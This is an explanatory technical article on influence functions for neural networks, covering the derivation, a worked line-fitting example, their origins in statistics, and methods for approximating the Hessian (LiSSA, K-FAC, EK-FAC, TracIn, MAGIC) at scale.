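# Influence functions in deep learning: finding mislabelled data, explaining predictions, correcting bias and unlearning

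## What an influence function is and how it came to neural networks

An influence function measures how a fitted model changes when one of its training examples is given slightly more or less weight. It is the derivative of the fitted model, or of a quantity measured on the model, with respect to that example's weight. The derivative gives an estimate, without retraining, of how the model would differ if the example had never been in the training set. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for models with few parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. Since then, researchers have used it to find wrong labels in training data, explain predictions by the examples behind them, correct bias, and remove the effect of particular data from a trained model.

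Training data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) divides them into methods that retrain the model on different subsets of the data and compare the results, and methods that use gradients instead of retraining. Influence functions belong to the second class.

### Training loss, gradient and Hessian

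A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The line y = θx has one parameter, while a large neural network has billions. Training starts from n examples, each usually an input x paired with a label y, and a loss function L(z, θ), which measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. The training loss R(θ) is the average loss over all n examples. The goal of training is to find the parameters that make R as small as possible, which are written θ̂ ("theta-hat").

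The gradient, written ∇, lists the slope of the loss in the direction of each parameter. The training loss is at a minimum at θ̂, so all its slopes there are zero. The gradient of a single example's loss usually isn't zero at θ̂, because slightly different parameters would fit that example better, but the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves around θ̂. With one parameter it is a single number, large for a narrow valley and small for a wide, flat one. With p parameters it has p rows and p columns.

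Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's effect on a model directly, by removing the example, training again and measuring what changed. Doing this for all n examples takes n extra training runs, which is impractical when n is in the millions and a single run already takes a lot of compute. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that for networks with several layers, finding one example's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. Influence functions estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining using only the gradient and the Hessian.

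### Deriving the formula

In the training loss every example carries the weight 1/n. Suppose that one example z gets an extra weight ε. The minimum then moves from θ̂ to some new point θ(ε), the minimiser of

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Choosing ε = −1/n cancels z's own term in the average, so that value of ε amounts to deleting z. The task is to find how θ(ε) depends on ε. Koh and Liang give the standard textbook argument, which they describe as not fully rigorous. It begins from the fact that all slopes vanish at the new minimum too, the first-order optimality condition:

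∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This can't be solved as it stands, since both gradients sit at the unknown point θ(ε). But for small ε the new minimum lies close to the old one, and the gradient at a nearby point is roughly the old gradient plus the curvature times the distance moved. Write Δ for the move, θ(ε) − θ̂. Then

∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0,

where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of z's own loss. The leading term, ∇R(θ̂), is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The product of ε, ∇²L and Δ is negligible, because Δ is itself about as small as ε and so the product shrinks like ε². That leaves ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + HΔ ≈ 0. Solving for Δ, dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero gives the influence of z on the parameters:

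dθ(ε)/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), at ε = 0.

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Multiplying the influence by −1/n gives the predicted change in the parameters when z is deleted, which is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Parameters are rarely what anyone wants to know about, least of all in a network with a billion of them. The usual object is a query, meaning a test example or model output whose training sources someone is looking for. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q changes at a rate equal to its own gradient multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move:

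dL(q, θ(ε))/dε = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the whole right-hand side is one number.

Without H⁻¹, the formula would only measure whether the two examples pull the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian adds what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. If z pulls the parameters in a direction in which the rest of the data vary little, moving that way barely increases the loss on the other examples, so z has a large influence.

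They showed the difference this makes with logistic regression, a linear model that outputs the probability of one of two classes, trained to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, and every training 1 appeared to hinder this, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of two images. With H⁻¹, many of the harmful training images were 7s that differed greatly, for this model, from the test image, and so lowered the predicted probability that it was a 7. In logistic regression, a training example's gradient also contains a factor that is larger the worse the model fits that example. Leaving this factor out exaggerated the influence of many images that had almost none. The common alternative, searching for the most similar training images, leaves out both H⁻¹ and this factor.

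The derivation makes three assumptions. The first is that θ̂ is a true minimum, so that ∇R(θ̂) drops out. The second is that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, curving upward in every direction, which guarantees that H exists and has an inverse. The third is that the change is small, because the discarded terms grow with ε. Logistic regression with a mild penalty on large parameters meets the first two, but neural networks generally do not. Their training often stops short of a minimum, their loss has many valleys and saddles, and a popular building block, the rectified linear unit, has a kink where no second derivative exists. Whether a change is small depends on how strongly the example affects the fit, so removing even one example in a million can be a large change.

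### Which sign means what

The derivative of the query's loss is positive when extra weight on z would raise that loss, in other words when z does harm. For most purposes the reverse is handier. The influence score of a training example is therefore the predicted rise in a measured loss if the example is removed:

score = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive score marks a helpful example, whose removal should make the loss go up. A negative score marks a harmful one.

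Papers use different sign conventions for influence, so a reader who moves between them can easily confuse helpful examples with harmful ones. Koh and Liang define their basic quantity as the derivative as an example's weight increases, so a negative value means the example is helpful, but they reverse the sign when reporting which images helped. Hammoudeh and Lowd call influence positive when an example improves the measure of quality, and they call examples with positive influence "proponents" and those with negative influence "opponents".

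*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a study of language classifiers, also flips the sign so that positive means supportive. But its scores concern the model's confidence in the prediction it actually makes, so if that prediction is wrong, a training example with a high positive score supports the mistake. The study also omits the factor 1/n and rescales the scores to average zero across the training set. Neither change affects the ranking of the examples. At an exact minimum, the rescaling also preserves the signs, because the training examples' gradients, and therefore their scores, already sum to zero. Away from a minimum, it can make a weakly positive score negative.

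### Four points and a line

In an example small enough to check by hand, we fit the line y = θx to four training points: (1, 1) three times, and (4, 0). We assume the true relation is y = x, so the last point is mislabelled and should be (4, 4). The loss is half the squared residual, ½(y − θx)², where the residual is the gap between label and prediction. For a single point, the gradient is −x(y − θx) and the second derivative is x².

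The slope of the training loss is (19θ − 3)/4, because the squared inputs add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 19 and the products of input and label add up to 3. The slope is zero at θ̂ = 3/19, or about 0.158. The Hessian is 19/4 = 4.75. The three correct points alone would give θ = 1, so the one wrong point has moved the fit most of the way to a flat line, θ = 0.

For the point (4, 0), the gradient at θ̂ is 16 × 0.158 = 2.526. Dividing by the Hessian and changing the sign gives an influence on θ of −0.532, so extra weight on this point pushes θ down, as expected. Removing the point means giving it a weight of −1/4, so the predicted rise in θ is 0.133. Retraining on the three remaining points actually raises θ by 0.842, to 1. The prediction has the right sign but is less than a sixth of the actual change, because the Hessian still includes the deleted point's curvature.

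The query is a new test point, also (1, 1). Its loss under the fitted line is 0.355, and the gradient of that loss is −0.842. Removing each kind of training point has the following results.

| Training point removed | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ | Influence score for the query | Actual change in the query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the (1, 1) points | −0.044 | −0.047 | +0.037 | +0.040 |
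| (4, 0) | +0.133 | +0.842 | −0.112 | −0.355 |

The approximation is accurate to within about a tenth for an ordinary point but poor for the point that dominates the fit. Even then, the sign is correct, and the wrongly labelled point gets by far the largest of the four scores.

Looking for the error among the largest residuals would have worked less well. At θ̂ the line misses the wrong label by 0.632 and each of the three correct labels by 0.842, so the search would have started with the correct ones. The mislabelled point has a smaller residual because it has pulled the line towards itself. The formula still identifies it because the gradient multiplies the residual by the input, which is 4 at that point.

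The same method can estimate the effect of correcting an example instead of deleting it. Koh and Liang treat a correction as moving weight from the old version of the example to the new one, so the influence of the change is the difference between the two versions' influences. If the example (4, 0) is corrected to (4, 4), the predicted rise in θ is 0.842, and refitting gives exactly the same rise. The approximation is exact here because the Hessian of a linear model with squared loss depends only on the inputs, so changing a label doesn't affect it.

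### The origins in statistics

The derivative is older than its use for tracing errors to individual data points. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, started from the ordinary jackknife. That method recomputes an estimate with each observation omitted in turn, then combines the results to judge the estimate's variance and bias. Omitting an observation gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead lowered its weight by a small amount ε, expanded the result in powers of ε, and considered the limit as ε goes to zero.

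One of Jaeckel's examples is an estimate chosen so that some function h of the data and the parameter averages to zero. The derivative of the estimate with respect to the weight of one observation is minus the value of h at that observation, divided by the average slope of h. If h is the gradient of a loss, this is the formula −H⁻¹∇L for a model with one parameter. Jaeckel used the derivatives to estimate the variance of the estimate, by summing their squares over all n observations and dividing by n².

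Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the same object for a different reason, to understand how robust an estimator is. He treated an estimator as a functional, a rule that turns a whole distribution of data into a number. The influence curve is essentially the first derivative of this functional, and it describes how the estimate reacts to a little contamination at any given point. For instance, an observation far enough out can shift a mean by any amount but moves a median only slightly. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) credits Hampel with introducing influence functions in robust statistics and Jaeckel with introducing them for estimating standard errors.

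R. Dennis Cook, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, wanted to find the particular observations that drive a fit. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a measure, now known as Cook's distance, of how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation is removed. It expresses that movement in terms of confidence regions around the original fit. A shift to the edge of the 10% region is little cause for concern, but a shift to the edge of the 50% region is worrying.

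Computing the measure directly would take n + 1 separate regressions, but linear regression has an exact shortcut. Removing an observation changes the coefficients by an amount that depends on its residual and its leverage, a number v between 0 and 1 that reflects how unusual its inputs are. The exact change equals the influence-function estimate divided by 1 − v. For the point (4, 0) above, v is 16/19, so dividing the estimate of 0.133 by 3/19 gives the true change of 0.842.

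Cook tried the measure on a well-known dataset that relates US employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1951 had the largest distance, and removing it would shift the estimate to the edge of the 35% confidence region. Neither of the usual warning signs would have singled out 1951, since 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error and 1962 had the largest leverage. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

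Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the analysis from single observations to groups, using data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida as an example. Koh and Liang cite their textbook, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), for the parameter formula. Cook (1986) had doubts about basing such diagnostics on Hampel's influence curve, which requires a suitable functional of the true distribution behind the data. He thought the curve might hinder more than help outside the design of robust estimators. The version used in machine learning avoids this difficulty because it differentiates with respect to the weights of the training examples.

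Statisticians kept working on the approximation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* traces a closely related estimate, which removes the deleted example's own curvature from the Hessian, back to at least 1981. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano (2018) gave explicit finite-sample bounds on the error of the linear approximation and reported that it could be ten times faster than repeatedly refitting a model.

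### The move to neural networks

By 2017 machine learning had made little use of influence functions. Koh and Liang mention a few exceptions, such as fast cross-validation for kernel methods, and name two obstacles, the computation needed for second derivatives and assumptions about the loss that modern models violate. Scale was a large part of the problem. The 1980 regression paper worked with 24 observations and 10 parameters, so its Hessian had 100 entries. One of the smaller models in the 2017 paper, a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, had 7,840 parameters and a Hessian of about 61 million entries. A network with a billion parameters would have a Hessian of 10¹⁸ entries, which would be infeasible to invert.

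Influence functions can be computed without building the Hessian. The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one gradient. Iterative methods can approximate this product using ordinary Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Automatic differentiation software can compute both gradients and Hessian-vector products for almost any model. Multiplying the inverse Hessian by the query's gradient first saves work, because this product has to be computed only once per query. Scoring each training example then takes one more gradient and one dot product.

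Koh and Liang used practical workarounds where the formula's assumptions failed. If a network had not reached a minimum, or its Hessian had directions of downward curvature, they replaced the loss around the trained parameters with an upward-curving quadratic. They did this by damping, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the matrix inverts stably. Away from a minimum ∇R is no longer zero, but they argued that the formula can still be used to compare examples, even when its absolute values are wrong. A step that re-optimises the model after a change in z's weight is approximately the sum of two parts, one that follows the leftover gradient and is the same for every example, and one that depends on z. The formula estimates the second part. For losses with a kink, they calculated influence on a smoothed copy of the loss and left the trained model unchanged.

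None of this proves that the scores will be right for a given network. The argument holds near a local minimum, and how close a real network gets to one has to be measured. When Koh and Liang tested a network that had not converged, the predicted and actual changes agreed well. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, because they had to retrain it repeatedly to check the scores.

The paper became widely known in large part because it showed a range of uses. Koh and Liang used the scores to compare how two image classifiers reached the same correct answer, to trace a hospital-readmission model's errors to four children in its training data, and to choose which emails in a spam dataset a person should check for wrong labels. They also showed that slightly altering training images can change a classifier's predictions on chosen test images.

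An influence function describes a small local change, but many practical questions concern large ones, such as how all the patients from one hospital affected a model. Because the formula is linear, its prediction for a group is the sum of its predictions for the members. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. The four-point fit shows a slight version of this, since removing all three correct points lowers θ from 0.158 to 0, while the three predictions add up to a fall of 0.133.

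## Computing influence scores for a neural network

To score training examples for a neural network, a researcher works through four steps:

1. Choose what to measure. It has to be a single number that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the loss on a query.
2. Compute the gradient of that number at the trained parameters.
3. Multiply this gradient by the inverse Hessian.
4. Compute the gradient of each training example's loss, take its inner product with the vector from step 3, and divide by n.

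For a classifier, the measured number is usually the loss on one test example. For a language model, *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) uses the average log-probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a completion. This is the negative of the loss, so the scores have the opposite sign. To find the examples behind one grammatical rule, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scores each training example on a correct sentence and on a near-identical incorrect one, and takes the difference. Some behaviours have no obvious loss because no reference answer exists. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, a second model grades how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and the grades weight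 the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities.

The gradients are routine to compute, although a training set of a million examples requires a million of them. The inverse-Hessian-vector product is much harder to compute. One product per query is enough, except when computing self-influence, which measures a training example's influence on its own loss and needs a separate product for every example.

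### Why the full Hessian is out of reach

A network with one million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹² entries. At four bytes per entry, storing it takes 4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 28 Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs. Because the Hessian is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but that still takes 2 terabytes. Koh and Liang estimate that building and inverting the Hessian takes about np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. With 50,000 training examples, building it takes 5 × 10¹⁶ operations and inverting it takes 10¹⁸.

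One solution is to use fewer parameters. A model with 100,000 of them has a Hessian of 40 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. For a larger network, researchers can treat everything below the last layer as fixed. Koh and Liang did this with Inception v3, an image classifier, by training only its top layer to tell dogs from fish. The result is a logistic regression on 2,048 features, so the Hessian has only about 4 million entries and the loss is convex. However, the scores leave out any effect a training example had on the earlier layers, which can matter a lot if those layers were trained on the same data.

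Another option is to keep only the diagonal of the Hessian. This reduces storage to p numbers and inversion to p divisions, but ignores all interactions between parameters. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) notes that diagonal approximations generally lack a controlled estimate of their error.

### Gauss–Newton curvature and damping

To avoid the downward curvature that can spoil the inverse, most current methods replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. The idea is to separate the two stages by which parameters affect the loss: the network turns parameters into outputs, and the loss function turns outputs into a number. The chain rule then splits the Hessian into two parts,

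H = G + R, with G = average of JᵀCJ over the training examples.

J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and C holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. R contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, weighted by how far each output is from its target. For the usual losses, C has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either, but R can have both positive and negative eigenvalues.

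Dropping R introduces little error when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, since the weights in R are then close to zero. But Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, caution that R can hold useful information about curvature, and that researchers in optimisation prefer G mainly because it makes training stable. For a classifier or language model, G also equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average product of a gradient with its own transpose when the labels are drawn at random from the model's predictions. First derivatives are therefore enough to estimate G, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out.

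G can still have zero curvature in some directions, so methods add damping by inverting G + λI instead, where λ is a positive number. The damped inverse divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of G by λ plus the eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. Damping changes almost nothing where the curvature is far above λ, but where it is far below, damping caps the multiplier at 1/λ so that nearly flat directions don't dominate the score. As λ grows, the multipliers become nearly equal and the ranking approaches that of plain gradient similarity, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes. No single value suits every model, because the scale of curvature varies widely. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small convolutional network, while Klochkov and Liu used 5 for models whose largest eigenvalues they estimated at between 270 and 5,600. Too large a value is easy to miss,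 because the scores still look reasonable. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports a useful check, the alignment between a query's gradient before and after the multiplication. It was 0.987, where 1 means no change of direction, so the curvature correction had done almost nothing. Repeating the ranking at several values of λ is also worthwhile.

### Iterative solvers

The conjugate gradient algorithm, a standard method for solving large systems of equations, turns the inversion into a minimisation. The vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt is H⁻¹v, because the expression's slope, Ht − v, is zero there. Each step takes one Hessian-vector product over the full training set. The algorithm reaches the exact answer after p steps and usually gets a good approximation in far fewer. Koh and Liang used it as their accurate reference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence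 Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is less common for neural networks because every step has to go through all the data. The algorithm also requires the expression to curve upward in every direction. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* applied it to a raw Hessian, where it repeatedly met negative curvature and stopped early.

Koh and Liang found a stochastic series much faster. The method, known as LiSSA, comes from work on optimisation by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, and it extends to matrices the geometric series 1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …, which converges for x between 0 and 2. It starts from r₀ = v, the gradient to be multiplied, and repeats

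rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁.

G̃ is the curvature on a small random batch of training examples, and α is a scaling factor that makes the series converge. The average of rⱼ approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v divided by α, so multiplying it by α gives the answer. Each step computes one Hessian-vector product on the batch, and the method stores only a few vectors of length p. Koh and Liang took 5,000 steps with one example each and averaged ten runs, which used fewer samples than the 55,000 images in their training set. A single run gave noisier scores but still found the most influential images. For bigger networks, Grosse and colleagues report that the method often takes thousands of steps.

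LiSSA has a reputation for instability, partly because its users had little guidance on setting α, the batch size and the number of steps. Klochkov and Liu derived rules for all three from two properties of G, its largest eigenvalue and its trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. Both can be estimated by multiplying G by random vectors. The rules are:

- Set α to 1 divided by the sum of the largest eigenvalue and λ.
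- Make the batch at least about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue.
- Run for a small multiple of 1/(αλ) steps.

The four-point line fit shows why the rule for batches is needed. The three ordinary points each have a curvature of 1 and the mislabelled point has 16, for an average of 4.75. Suppose α is 0.2, just under the limit of 1/4.75, with no damping. If each step uses all four points, the error shrinks to a twentieth of its previous size each time. If each step uses one random point, the old error is multiplied by 0.8 with probability 3/4 and by −2.2 with probability 1/4, so its mean square grows by 69% per step. The estimate is then still right on average, but useless in any single run. Drawing two points at a time, or halving α, keeps the error bounded.

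With λ = 5, the rules give batches of 100 images and 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and batches of 200 tokens and 2,000 steps for the language model Mistral 7B. A typical training text is longer than 200 tokens, so the batch requirement is easy to meet for language models. Klochkov and Liu ran the method on 7-billion-parameter models with four A100 GPUs. They approximated each product with G using three forward passes through the network and one backward pass, so 2,000 steps still require substantial computation for one query. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that the recursion is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on the same expression that conjugate gradients minimise. This explains why its settings behave like a learning rate and a batch size in ordinary training.

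Arnoldi iteration does most of its computation once, whereas LiSSA has to start again for every query. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) repeatedly multiply a starting vector b by the Hessian. The resulting vectors, b, Hb, H²b and so on, point increasingly towards the directions of strongest curvature, so the method can extract approximate top eigenvectors from them. Once every gradient is projected onto these eigenvectors, inverting the Hessian only requires dividing each coordinate by its eigenvalue. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) used 200 iterations and kept about 50 directions, which reduces each gradient to about 50 numbers. On a digit-recognition network, Schioppa and colleagues' method took 353 seconds to estimate the Hessian. LiSSA was about 10,000 times slower than their method at computing self-influence.

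Arnoldi iteration keeps only a few directions of high curvature and discards the rest. This seems an awkward choice, because the inverse Hessian gives most weight to directions of low curvature. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in language models the high-curvature directions may carry sentence structure and common wording, while low-curvature ones carry more specific content. If they are right, Arnoldi iteration keeps the part of the gradient that reflects structure and common wording, which the full formula would mostly suppress.

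### Kronecker factors

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse proposed in 2015 to speed up training, keeps all directions and simplifies the matrix instead. It first ignores curvature between layers, which reduces G to one separate block per layer. It then splits each block into two much smaller matrices.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W to give the output s = Wa, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ. In other words, the slope for any one weight is the input at one end of the connection times the output gradient at the other. Written as a single column, this gradient is the Kronecker product a ⊗ g, a list of every entry of a times every entry of g. The layer's block of G is the average of this column times its own transpose. Writing E for the average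 over examples, and with g computed for labels drawn from the model's predictions, the block is

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

The middle step treats the inputs and output gradients as statistically independent. This simplifies the inversion, because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To multiply a gradient by this inverse, one arranges the gradient as a matrix V of the same shape as W and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while A and S have a million each. Inverting A or S takes roughly 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁸ for the full block.

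Inputs and gradients are not really independent. For example, Hong and colleagues note that some weights are rarely active and also rarely receive large gradients, a pattern that K-FAC can't represent. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version that George and colleagues introduced in 2018, partly corrects this. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured average squared size of the gradient along that eigenvector. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, fitting K-FAC takes one pass over the training data, and EK-FAC's correction takes a second. After that, each query takes a few matrix multiplications and no iteration, and Grosse and colleagues could apply the method to models with about 50 billion parameters. The main burden is memory, since the factors take up many times more than the model's parameters, according to Quirke and colleagues.

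*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) argues that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. The derivation assumes that the true matrix and the approximation have the same eigenvectors, so it leaves out the curvature between layers and any error in the eigenvectors. LiSSA can approach the damped solution given enough steps, while EK-FAC's error stays fixed however long it runs. A newer method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's iterations.

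DataInf, by Kwon and colleagues (2024), is a shortcut for models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices alongside each chosen layer, so the number of trainable parameters is small. DataInf estimates the curvature of each layer from products ggᵀ, where g now stands for a training example's gradient in that layer. It then averages the inverses of these products instead of inverting their average. Each inverse has a closed form, the Sherman–Morrison formula, which *HyperINF* (2024) also describes in this setting:

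(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹v = (1/λ) [v − g (gᵀv)/(λ + gᵀg)].

Averaging the inverses needs only inner products, with no iterations and no stored matrix, but the result is an approximation of the inverse of the average. For the four curvatures in the line fit (1, 1, 1 and 16) with damping of 1, the correct inverse is 0.174 and the average of the inverses is 0.390. The approximation is worse when examples differ greatly in curvature.

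### Compressing the gradients

Even with a fast inverse, every query requires the gradients of all the training examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 28 gigabytes, so storing a million of them is impractical and recomputing them for each query is slow. *LoRIF* (2026) treats this as a bottleneck separate from the Hessian. The usual remedy is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with relatively few rows. Inner products between the shortened gradients are close, on average, to those between the originals.

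TRAK, by Park and colleagues (2023), flattens the gradient and applies one random matrix to it. TRAK then uses the covariance matrix of the projected gradients in place of the Hessian, and this matrix is small enough to invert directly. LoGra, by Choe and colleagues (2025), uses the a ⊗ g structure to project a and g separately, each with its own small matrix, so it never has to build the full gradient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, shortened a and g to 64 numbers each in their tests. At that setting, the million-entry gradient of a 1,000-by-1,000 layer becomes 4,096 numbers, and the layer's curvature matrix falls from 10¹² entries to about 17 million.

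TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues (2025), adds two kinds of rescaling. Before projecting the gradients, it divides them by the training optimiser's running estimate of their typical size. It then corrects for curvature with a matrix fitted to both training and query gradients, and scales every gradient to length one. This last step stops a few examples with huge gradients from topping every ranking, but it also turns the score into a cosine similarity, so the score's size no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

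Compressing the gradients adds random error to every score, and projecting them to fewer dimensions adds more. Compression is worthwhile when there are many queries, because the same stored gradients can be reused for each one.

### Following the training run

The simplest way to avoid the Hessian is to replace it with the identity matrix, so that each example's score is the inner product of its gradient with the query's gradient. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as the most drastic simplification of the classical formula. The method it proposes samples many parameter settings near the trained one and measures how the losses on the query and the training example vary together. This captures more than second-order curvature, but is less efficient than methods that fit the curvature once when there are many queries.

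TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), takes inner products at several points during training. When stochastic gradient descent takes a step on example z with learning rate η, the parameters move by −η∇L(z, θ), and the query's loss falls by about η times the inner product of the two gradients. Adding up these falls over every step that used z would give its total contribution. TracIn approximates the total using a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

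TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(q, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ).

Here θₖ and ηₖ are the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint k. A positive value means the example is helpful, as with influence scores. TracIn requires one gradient per training example per checkpoint. It does not account for what happens after each step, though, and later training on other examples can undo much of an early step's effect.

Accounting for later training brings curvature back in. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for removing z from step t of a run that ends with parameters θ_T. The predicted rise in the query's loss is

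ηₜ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁)] ∇L(z, θₜ).

Each factor in the square brackets describes how one later step, with its own learning rate and Hessian, shrinks or stretches the effect. If the learning rate, the Hessian and z's gradient stayed constant, and z took part in every step, the contributions would add up to the same series that LiSSA uses, and over a long run they would approach the inverse Hessian. The classical influence function can therefore be seen as a limiting case of following training step by step.

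SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues (2024), lies between the two. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. It needs only a handful of checkpoints, but it has to fit a curvature approximation such as EK-FAC at each one.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats a training run as one long calculation that turns the weights of the training examples into final parameters. It applies backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, to the entire calculation. One backward sweep per query gives the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example, without assuming that the loss is convex or that training has converged. The sweep needs the model's state at every step. MAGIC recomputes most states to save disk space, so the run has to be exactly repeatable. The original algorithm stores about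 log N states of an N-step run, which raises the computation to about N log N. Quirke and colleagues added a version that stores about √N states and keeps the computation proportional to N. For 10,000 steps, it stores about 100 states instead of 13.

An exact derivative can still be impossible to compute in practice. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to the full training of an 86-million-parameter language model. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the computation moved backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, that growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. The largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10³⁸, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient removed the overflow, but the resulting scores hardly predicted the results of retraining. Scores computed over short windows of training, typically 100 steps or fewer,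 were accurate.

Methods that trace an example's influence through training also have to account for the optimiser. Most of their formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example changes those averages, which alters many later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and found that it typically gave a 10% to over 300% higher rank correlation between predicted effects and those measured by retraining.

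### Comparisons and software

Hong and colleagues found that, on small networks, better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. This wasn't obvious in advance, since the influence formula itself rests on assumptions that networks violate. Their networks had up to eight layers, were small enough to allow the exact Hessian, and were trained on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits. They discarded eigenvalues below 0.0001 instead of using damping, which would have affected the methods unequally. They judged each method by its linear datamodelling score, the rank correlation between the effects it predicts for many training subsets and the effects measured by retraining on them. This took about 5,000 training runs per setting. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix generally scored highest, followed by Gauss–Newton without cross-layer terms, then EK-FAC,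 then K-FAC.

Hong and colleagues also measured how much each simplification contributed to the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. For an eight-layer network, the results depended on the length of training:

| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 passes over the data | Share of lost score, 10 passes | Share of curvature error, 1,000 passes | Share of lost score, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
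| Exact Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Dropping cross-layer terms | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Kronecker factors with corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Leaving eigenvalues uncorrected (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The largest errors in the matrix are often not the ones that affect the scores most. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with Gauss–Newton barely changes the matrix but accounts for most of the lost score. The paper's abstract attributes most of the curvature error and most of the lost score to K-FAC's eigenvalues, but in its own tables the eigenvalues never account for more than half of the lost score. Correcting the eigenvalues also seems to matter less elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with compressed gradients on models like GPT-2, saw no clear benefit from it and used plain K-FAC.

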